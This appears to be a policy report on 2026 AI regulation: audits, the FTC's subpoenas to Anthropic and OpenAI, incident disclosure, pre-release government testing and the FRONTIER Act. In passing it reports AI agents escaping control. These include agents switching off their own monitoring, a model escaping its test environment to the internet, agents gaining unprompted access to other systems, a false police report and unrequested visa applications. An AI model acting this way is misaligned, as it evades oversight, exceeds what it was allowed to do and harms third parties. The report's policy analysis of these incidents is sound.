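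Random assignment would help less than in Gujarat. If three firms were qualified to audit six developers, each developer would get the same auditor one year in three on average, and every auditor would expect to audit every developer again. Developers could no longer dismiss their auditors, but they could still offer the auditors' staff jobs, buy other services from the firms or give their researchers access to new models. Strict rules against such links might disqualify most of the people who understand the technology. Europe faces the same shortage when it looks for evaluators with no recent ties to AI companies.

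California has started to increase the supply of auditors. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that neither law requires companies to use these organisations or auditors. Much of the early demand may therefore come from Illinois, which does require audits.

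Repeat checks also work better on chimneys than on AI audits. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the result with a legal limit. In an AI audit, a second team could rerun a sample of safety tests on the same version of a model, or check whether monitoring was switched on during a given week. But it could not settle by measurement whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards, because that dispute was about what OpenAI's framework meant. Six reports a year would also be too few to reveal a suspicious pattern like the cluster of readings just under Gujarat's limit.

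The value of an honest audit also depends on what happens after a bad result. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close, which gave the dirtiest plants a strong reason to clean up once their auditors began reporting honestly. In Illinois a developer whose audit reveals a first violation faces a penalty of at most $1m, which could be less than the audit costs.

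## The US Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI law to enforce, so its main power over AI developers comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy, much like the state law under which California sued OpenAI. In 2026 the FTC began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI organisations. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI long compulsory demands on 14 October, and later that month it required Anthropic executives to testify. By early December it did not appear to have brought a case against either company.

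### Orders for a study and demands for evidence

The FTC can compel information through orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which it usually uses to study a market or practice, and through civil investigative demands, which it usually uses to gather evidence of a suspected violation. The table is based on the agency's guide to its powers, FTC (2025), and the statute on investigative demands in the U.S. Code.

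| | Section 6(b) order | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose | A study, with no particular offence in view | A possible case |
| What the FTC must state | Its questions | The suspected conduct and the law it may break |
| What it can require | Written reports and answers | Documents, objects, sworn answers and oral testimony |
| If the recipient refuses | A court order, and a daily penalty after a notice and 30 days' grace | A court order, then punishment for contempt |

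In January 2024 the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic, gave the investors influence over product releases or harmed competition. The companies had 45 days to answer. The FTC also asked what they had told other governments on the same subjects, which let its staff compare the answers. A year later the staff published a report. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's chair, found the report useful but objected to a speculative section about effects on competition.

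In September 2025, the FTC sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character Technologies. It asked how they tested for harm to children before and after launch, made money from users' attention and enforced age limits (FTC, 2025).

A study is less threatening than an investigation, but the FTC can still share confidential material with other enforcement agencies and publish parts of what it learns. It said in 2024 that findings from such orders could inform its future actions. A study fails if officials question the wrong firms. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. It said that its 2024 study of the subject had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" because it had questioned consultancies instead of the businesses that set the prices, according to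 National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*.

### How a civil investigative demand works

The FTC can issue a demand to anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant information, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. It must describe the documents clearly enough for the recipient to identify them, but the description can be very broad. In its October pricing orders, the FTC defined documents to include text messages, files on employees' own phones and material in chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. If it used the same definition in its demand to Anthropic, the company would have to search its employees' conversations with Claude.

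The company's lawyers then negotiate with FTC staff over what it must produce. The agency expects "meaningful discussions with staff" about scope, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational policy* (2024). A company might propose covering a shorter period, producing a sample of records or delivering them in stages. Definitions can matter more than the number of pages. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents. OpenAI told California's investigators of about 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents. If the FTC accepted a narrow definition of an incident, it might receive dozens of records instead of thousands.

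The company has the advantage of knowing which records exist, but FTC staff control the timetable. When the FTC overhauled its rules in 2012, it proposed granting extra time only to recipients who were making progress toward compliance (Federal Register, 2012).

A company that cannot reach agreement with FTC staff can petition the FTC to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days. It must first discuss its objections with the staff. The commissioners decide the petition, and the FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice* gives them 40 days. The company must meanwhile comply with any part it hasn't challenged. The FTC publishes petitions and its rulings on them, so filing one reveals an investigation that was still secret.

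If the company still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Judges have a "strictly limited" role at this stage and must generally enforce a demand that is reasonably relevant and not unduly burdensome. A company's best protection is therefore to negotiate. In a comment to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the FTC's consumer protection staff wrote that agencies should show restraint in drafting demands because courts defer to them. Cole, Kraver and Nash (2025) reproduce the papers from a case in which the FTC rejected a petition from a car dealer, Leader Automotive, and then asked a court to enforce its demand.

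The company must answer questions under oath, and a named person who knows the facts must certify that it has handed over everything the demand covers. That person risks prosecution for a false statement, which may make them search harder, but the certificate doesn't make gaps easier to spot.

Under the statute, the FTC can also require executives to testify in private before its investigators. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* described this as testimony before Congress. Witnesses can bring a lawyer, who may object to questions that call for legally protected information but may not otherwise interrupt. Investigators can ask who knew about an incident and when, and compare the answers with the company's documents.

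The FTC normally keeps its investigations secret, but in July 2023 The Washington Post published a redacted copy of a demand the agency had sent to OpenAI about ChatGPT, as ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* recounts. The FTC does not appear to have announced how that investigation ended.

### Consent orders

After an investigation the FTC can drop the matter, file a complaint or settle. A company that settles accepts a binding order and gives up its right to challenge it in court, but does not admit liability. The FTC invites public comment on the proposed order for 30 days before deciding whether to make it final.

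Such orders usually last 20 years. A company generally owes no civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5, but if it breaks an order, it can owe more than $50,000 for each violation, and a court can also require it to change its conduct. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5bn in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken that order.

A settlement without a fine can therefore be expensive. If an AI developer spends $3m a year complying with a 20-year order and has a 10% chance of later paying a $500m penalty for breaking it, the order costs the developer $110m on average, ignoring interest. Much of that cost comes from uncertainty, because the company must keep its safety promises when it sells models that it has not yet designed.

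A change in political leadership can end an FTC order early. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson dissented, arguing that the FTC had to prove substantial injury and should not punish a developer for what customers might do with a general-purpose tool. The agency had cancelled the order by the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chair. An AI developer might accept strict terms in the hope that a later commission will remove them, or reject them because a later commission could enforce them more harshly.

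### The 2026 investigation

On 25 September 2026 Ferguson told an audience in Texas that developers should be responsible for what their agents do. He objected to calling agents autonomous and said audit trails showed that the agents had been following instructions. He also suggested that the FTC's power over companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. Five days later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating.

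The FTC does not have to prove intent in a consumer protection case, which avoids one problem with hacking law. Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the main federal hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, which is hard to apply when an agent gains access unprompted. Under consumer protection law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

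An unfairness charge would be awkward for Ferguson after his dissent in Rytr, and the FTC would have to show how attacks on other companies' systems injured consumers. A deception charge fits the FTC's requests better. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Officials can compare incident records with advertisements to check whether a company's promises to customers contradicted what its engineers were seeing.

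On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. On 4 November, Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that the FTC had set no public date for the testimony and had taken no formal action against either company. Nothing newer about the investigation appears to be public.

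OpenAI said it would work constructively with the agency. Anthropic responded most fully in the filing for its stock market listing, which became public on the day of the testimony demands. It warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. It had some grounds for this concern. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Commerce Department had briefly restricted their export. The FTC investigation is weaker evidence of unequal treatment, since OpenAI received a similar demand on the same day.

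The listing probably makes Anthropic more willing to settle. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value above $1tn. If an open investigation reduced that by 0.1%, the owners would lose more than $1bn, far more than they are likely to spend on legal fees.

The investigation also includes METR, the non-profit research group that both developers used to analyse incidents. The FTC Act mostly covers businesses run for profit, so the agency would have difficulty charging METR with a violation. But the statute on investigative demands applies to any legal entity that holds relevant information, so METR is more likely to be a witness than a defendant. The FTC plans to send demands to outside organisations later, and could ask METR for unpublished records from its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. If outside evaluators have to give their notes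 to the FTC, however, developers may let them see less.

### Whether enforcement discourages disclosure

A deception case usually begins with something the company said, so critics of enforcement can argue that it punishes the companies that publish most about safety. A detailed report gives investigators dozens of statements to check against the developer's internal records, far more than they would have from a rival that published nothing. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI asked for everything the company had said about its products' limitations and risks, so the investigation covered even candid warnings.

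Promises carry the same risk. On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, leading developers signed a pledge at the White House to police their own work. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce such commitments. Walker notes that the companies mostly agreed to do what they were already doing. Lawyers worried about a broken promise would advise this, but it may only show that the White House asked for little.

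Defenders of enforcement reply that only false or careless claims are at risk. The law is slightly harsher, because an honest mistake can also mislead customers. But the FTC generally asks whether a company had a reasonable basis for a claim when it made it, which a developer can show if it kept its test results. To recover money for consumers after an administrative case, the FTC must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

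Enforcement also gives safety reports much of their value. Milgrom's theory of disclosure assumes that companies cannot lie. Without a penalty for lying, a careless developer could publish the same reassuring report as a careful one, and customers would have no reason to believe either.

Whether developers publish detailed reports depends largely on how well officials distinguish mistakes from deception. Suppose a detailed report earns a developer $10m in customers' trust, and a case over a false statement would cost it $200m. A careful developer with a 1% chance of such a case expects to lose $2m, so it publishes, while a careless one with a 20% chance expects to lose $40m, so it doesn't. If the FTC also pursued honest mistakes, the careful developer's chance might rise to 10%. Its expected loss would then be $20m, and it wouldn't publish either.

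Silence can also be costly. In the same example, suppose a developer that publishes nothing has a one-in-four chance of a $100m case over an incident it concealed, which costs it $25m on average. Even if officials punish mistakes, the careful developer would publish because doing so would cost it only $10m, while the careless developer would still keep quiet because publishing would cost it $30m.

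Recent events suggest that not disclosing incidents is risky. According to Walker, the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it. In asking a court for an injunction against OpenAI, Florida's attorney general cited press reports of incidents that the company had not made public. California's complaint against OpenAI also cites such incidents.

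Companies also kept revealing embarrassing incidents after the FTC's investigation became public. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false report of a homicide to police in Philadelphia, and OpenAI disclosed that its internal agents had been able to switch off monitoring. This is only weak evidence that enforcement does not discourage disclosure, because two months is a short time, some disclosures were not fully voluntary, and nobody outside the companies knows what they left out. In October a federal task force, which Ferguson co-chairs, told all AI companies to report incidents immediately.

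Any effect of the subpoenas is likely to appear first in the detail of reports that no law requires. California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks, so they can't withdraw those in response to the FTC. They could still cut an account of a failed experiment from a voluntary report, or replace a number with a vague description. General warnings would not be a reliable defence either. In 2019 Facebook paid $100m to settle charges by the US securities regulator that it had described misuse of users' data as a possibility when it knew the misuse had happened.

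### What aviation did about it

American aviation faced the same problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976.

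NASA removes names and identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA agrees not to use reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. It can still investigate the event using other evidence and record a violation. The scheme has received well over a million reports, although that total doesn't show how many pilots would have reported without protection.

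Denmark is a more direct comparison. In 2001 it changed its law to protect air traffic controllers who reported mistakes, and reports rose from about fifteen a year to more than nine hundred in the first year. The same law also made it an offence not to report, so the protection can't be credited with the whole increase. But the old system, under which reporters could be punished, had clearly missed nearly all mistakes.

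These schemes mainly protect individuals, and AI developers are companies. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines, which can avoid a fine by reporting their own violations and correcting them. Southwest Airlines used it in 2007 after missing fuselage inspections on 46 aircraft, but kept flying them, and an FAA supervisor knew. When inspectors exposed this, the FAA proposed a $10.2m fine. A company can abuse leniency if officials accept its report without checking that it has corrected the violation.

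Aviation's protections cover confidential incident reports but do not excuse an airline that misleads passengers about its safety. AI regulators could likewise protect incident reports and prosecute false advertising. The current US arrangement does not separate the two, because the official who co-chairs the task force demanding incident reports also leads the agency investigating the companies. The FAA's 1975 reporting scheme had a similar weakness.

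Sending reports to a neutral recipient would help, but removing names would do little, because only a few companies train frontier models and an unusual incident would identify the company. Developers would therefore need a legal limit on how agencies could use the reports. Section 21B of the FTC Act is a narrow precedent. It shields organisations such as internet providers and credit bureaus from liability when they volunteer information about suspected fraud, but it does not cover a developer reporting on its own models.

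## Testing before release in the United States

The FTC investigates what companies have already done. Other federal officials want to examine new AI models before public release, but no statute gives them a general right to do so. They rely on voluntary agreements with developers, an executive order requesting cooperation and, since June 2026, pressure backed by trade law. That summer the administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A bill in Congress would replace some of this bargaining with written rules.

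### From a reporting duty to voluntary agreements

President Joe Biden first tried to compel developers to share information. His executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected it from theft and the results of their own safety tests, but they did not have to hand over the model. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

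Voluntary testing continued when Trump succeeded Biden. The US AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department office set up by Biden's officials, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release and for joint research on risks and safeguards, but gave the office no power to delay a launch. Trump's officials kept the office and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

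Testing before release gives the government early knowledge of what the next models can do. It gives developers access to testers with skills and secret information they lack, particularly on weapons and hacking. OpenAI reported that in 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and that the company fixed them within a business day. Developers may also gain influence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June, under which CAISI would work out its test methods with the developers it tests. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that whoever defines such a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous.

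The office is small for this job. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it receives $10m a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At $250,000 per employee, that would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In August members of Congress began asking why the office had stopped publishing its findings. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told AP that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others hope that the connection will bring more money.

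### Which releases the administration held back

In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a plan for federal rules, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. According to the plan, the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria. Public accounts identify two such episodes, both in June 2026, which affected three models.

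| Model | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using it | Anthropic took it offline for everyone, and access returned after weeks of negotiation |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | The same order covered it | Anthropic took it offline for everyone; on 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use it |
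| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit it to customers the government approved | OpenAI agreed, and said it expected a wider release within weeks |

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had warned in April that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and officials feared that criminals or hostile states would use such models to attack important networks. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, probably because it could not reliably tell users' nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that developers consider whether they need controls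 to check nationality.

OpenAI received only a request. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reports that both the company and the administration considered GPT-5.6 on a par with Mythos. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Its main rival had just lost two products, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. For the developer in the earlier worked example, whose product would earn €2m a day, a two-week hold would cost €28m.

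In July the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said that officials were starting to decide which organisations could use the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, a White House official denied that the government approved releases, and said that cooperation was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to launch. This description fits the request to OpenAI, at least formally, but not the order to Anthropic, which was compulsory.

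ARI's phrase therefore overstates what is publicly known. The government restricted three models and delayed their general release, but no public account describes a model that it blocked permanently. Some holds may have stayed secret. Developers also hold back models on their own. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*.

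### A voluntary programme with confidential rules

In early June, shortly before these holds, Trump signed an executive order on testing that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials had not yet written the detailed framework when they restricted the three models.

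The White House framework for testing AI models was finished by the beginning of August and kept confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its GPT-6 Astra model only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process productive.

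One rule that leaked is that the tests would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Officials told American developers this on 4 August, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American companies face a review that some of their competitors escape. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer their models for inspection by the US government. But open-weight models are also the hardest to withdraw if a danger emerges after release, because thousands of people may already have copies.

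Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defended the loose arrangement, saying that a regulatory regime would harm the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours of its adoption. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the tests mainly give the government early knowledge of new capabilities. Some of what it learns could help with its own hacking and defence, which is a reason to keep the findings private but a weaker reason to hide the criteria. If the criteria are secret, companies can't prepare to meet them, and outsiders can't judge whether officials applied the same standard to everybody.

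In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The policy may protect American networks, but it makes the British institute wait for American testers who have an eighth of its budget.

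In October the White House turned its attention to AI incidents. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted twenty visa applications through a public form, none of which the department processed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the administration then took a more active stance. Its task force described reporting and fixing such incidents as a national security obligation for all AI companies, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Such an announcement doesn't create a legal duty by itself, but companies may still obey because the government can restrict their exports and investigate their marketing.

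### The pledge at the White House

On 29 September Trump and six technology leaders signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

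- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it entering other people's systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

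None of the four layers has the government run tests or receive reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies had to police themselves. Its auditors would judge whether a company's controls worked, a slightly wider task than in Illinois, where auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework. But each company would choose its auditor and would not have to publish the findings. The FTC could still treat a broken promise as deception.

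The timing shows why the administration wanted a visible response. Days earlier, OpenAI had halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped its test environment and reached the internet. The companies made a promise, and in return the president publicly endorsed self-regulation while Congress was considering a law.

### What informal bargaining gained and what it cost

Informal pressure worked quickly. Officials restricted Anthropic's models within days of their launch, and two weeks later they had agreed on terms for a limited return of Mythos 5. Congress had passed no law on frontier models that authorized these actions. Officials could also adjust the terms as they learned more, and companies that wanted a quick release had a strong reason to cooperate with the tests.

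One drawback was unequal treatment. Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request, although officials considered their models comparable. This may be because Anthropic had already launched its models and OpenAI had not. But Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the administration over military use of its technology, and the investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, publicly blamed Amodei for describing Mythos as a weapon. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell how much these disputes affected the government's decisions. Gold also found that companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

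Companies also had little chance of appeal. Export control law exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary court review, and a company that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge. Brad Carson, who heads a political fund that supports AI safety, accepted that the government should be able to recall dangerous models but called the process "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic similarly supported a power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

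The greatest harm may be that companies disclose less. Anthropic's warning in April helped create the concern that led to the June order. A rival that found the same abilities in its model could decide to describe them less vividly. Published criteria would not remove this incentive, but they would let a company estimate the consequences of a candid warning.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

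Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the main proposal for a federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its text of 22 July would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to oversee developers, but would not require the government to test any model before release. The table compares it with OpenAI's June plan, which would require such testing.

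| | OpenAI's plan | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests or checks | CAISI tests the most capable models before release; private auditors check compliance every year | Private auditors check every large developer yearly; licensed private verifiers also assess the very largest at least every six months |
| Can the government block a release? | No, it can only recommend changes | Yes, by emergency order, if a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
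| Deadline | Set by law; the developer may release the model if CAISI misses it | None before release, but emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days |
| Who pays | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire the auditors | Developers hire the verifiers and auditors, and pay a fee that covers only the cost of registration |
| State law | Overridden where it covers the same frontier risks | Overridden on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

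The licensed verifiers would work only for developers whose groups had earned over $5bn and spent at least $10bn on AI in the past three years. They would judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate, including for models it used only internally. They would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

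Each company would still choose and pay its verifier, but the Under Secretary would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. The dishonest auditor in the earlier example lost all its clients when it was exposed, and the bill would make that loss a legal consequence. But the bill would also weaken the deterrent, because victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

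The bill would also close the gap in state laws that let the summer's intrusions go unreported. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

The power to stop a model would belong to the Secretary of Commerce and would work in stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a term that the bill defines much as New York does. Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem.
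2. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary can follow this with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew it after making a new finding.

A developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Before a final order was issued, courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one. The developer in the worked example could therefore lose €90m before a judge looked at the evidence. If it asked for a hearing on the first day, the provisional order would expire after 37 days at most. Breaking an order could cost $10m a day.

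The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This appears aimed at holds like those in June, but it would not reliably prevent them. The government could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. A company could also keep agreeing to informal requests, because winning a lawsuit might take more time and lose it more goodwill than accepting a short delay.

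The bill would make much of California's, New York's and Illinois's laws unenforceable, probably including New York's registration and assessments. Its fee would pay for the federal register but not for supervising the companies on it, so the largest developers would save money. States could still enforce general laws such as those California used to sue OpenAI, and their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and seek penalties of up to $1m a day.

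The bill would make the state rules unenforceable as soon as it became law, but companies would have a year to publish federal safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports. Khan warned that OpenAI's plan risked the same gap between state and federal rules.

### Anthropic's plan and ARI's alternative

According to Khan, Anthropic also published a plan on 10 June under which the government would test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and could stop or reverse the release of any that failed.

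Anthropic's plan includes both a government test and a power to block. OpenAI's plan includes only the test, and the FRONTIER Act includes only the power to block. Anthropic proposed its plan two days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models.

ARI's plan would involve a judge much sooner than the FRONTIER Act would. A senior official could halt a model immediately, but the order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The halt would continue for a limited time while the court considered the request. This would give a company some protection against political retaliation without leaving a dangerous model in use while the court decided. Government examiners would inspect developers from the start, and accredited private verifiers would help only once there were enough of them. States could keep stricter laws. Of these proposals, ARI's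 would require the most work from government staff, who would have to examine every covered developer and prepare a court case within three days of an emergency halt.

### When the tester misses its deadline

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to finish testing a model by a date set in law. If it lacked the people or computers to do so, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan argues that this makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity. An overloaded regulator normally delays releases, but here it would allow untested models to be released, and a government that wanted to weaken the law could leave posts unfilled.

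If a test takes five specialists 30 days, an office with twenty specialists can test four models at once. If the deadline is also 30 days and developers submit six models in the same month, two go on sale untested. Six submissions in a month is plausible because companies often answer a rival's launch with their own. The office could instead spread its staff over all six, but each test would get a third less work. Developers might also submit models in busy months on purpose. They might answer the testers' questions slowly too, unless the 30 days began only when CAISI had everything it needed.

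Khan suggests giving the regulator a limited extension when it misses the deadline. In the example, the two remaining models would then wait up to 30 more days. If each would have earned $2m a day, the delay would cost their developers up to $120m in total. Ten more specialists, enough to test all six models on time, would cost about $2.5m a year. An extension would therefore give developers a strong reason to want a well-staffed regulator, whereas release by default gives them a reason to prefer an understaffed one.

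Khan estimates that an earlier House draft, which Obernolte wrote with Democrat Lori Trahan, would have given CAISI about $100m a year, ten times its present budget. More money alone may not be enough, because she expects the main shortage to be experts, whom developers can pay more. She is less concerned about computing power, since running tests needs much less of it than training a model. Still, she thinks the government could test models itself faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could, because there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

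The FRONTIER Act sets no release deadline, but staffing would still limit it. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with room for clients. The duty would never begin if no organisation qualified, and it would be delayed if officials were slow to process applications. An emergency order would also expire if officials could not complete their finding in time, and in either case the developer could carry on as before.

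American drug companies are in the opposite position, since they cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. Slow reviews cost them sales, and in 1992 they accepted fees to pay for more reviewers.

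## Regulators funded by the firms they oversee

The fees that American drug companies accepted in 1992 became a popular model for AI in 2026, when several proposals called for developers to fund the body that oversees them. New York's assessment and Europe's platform fee recover the costs of a government office, while some of the newer American plans would give oversight to a private body.

### An AI version of FINRA

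The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must join it, pay its fees and follow its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a Finra-like AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The administration wanted to reassure companies that had complained about its improvised restrictions on new models in June. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, the president had not yet seen it, and it was unclear how the regulator would be funded, according to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

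Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published a fuller proposal a few days earlier, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a federally overseen standards body whose board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Hassabis did not specify who would set the budget.

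His employer had already suggested something similar. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* cited FINRA, the state bar associations and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid as precedents. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, Google's version would pay competitive salaries and be run by both independent and industry representatives.

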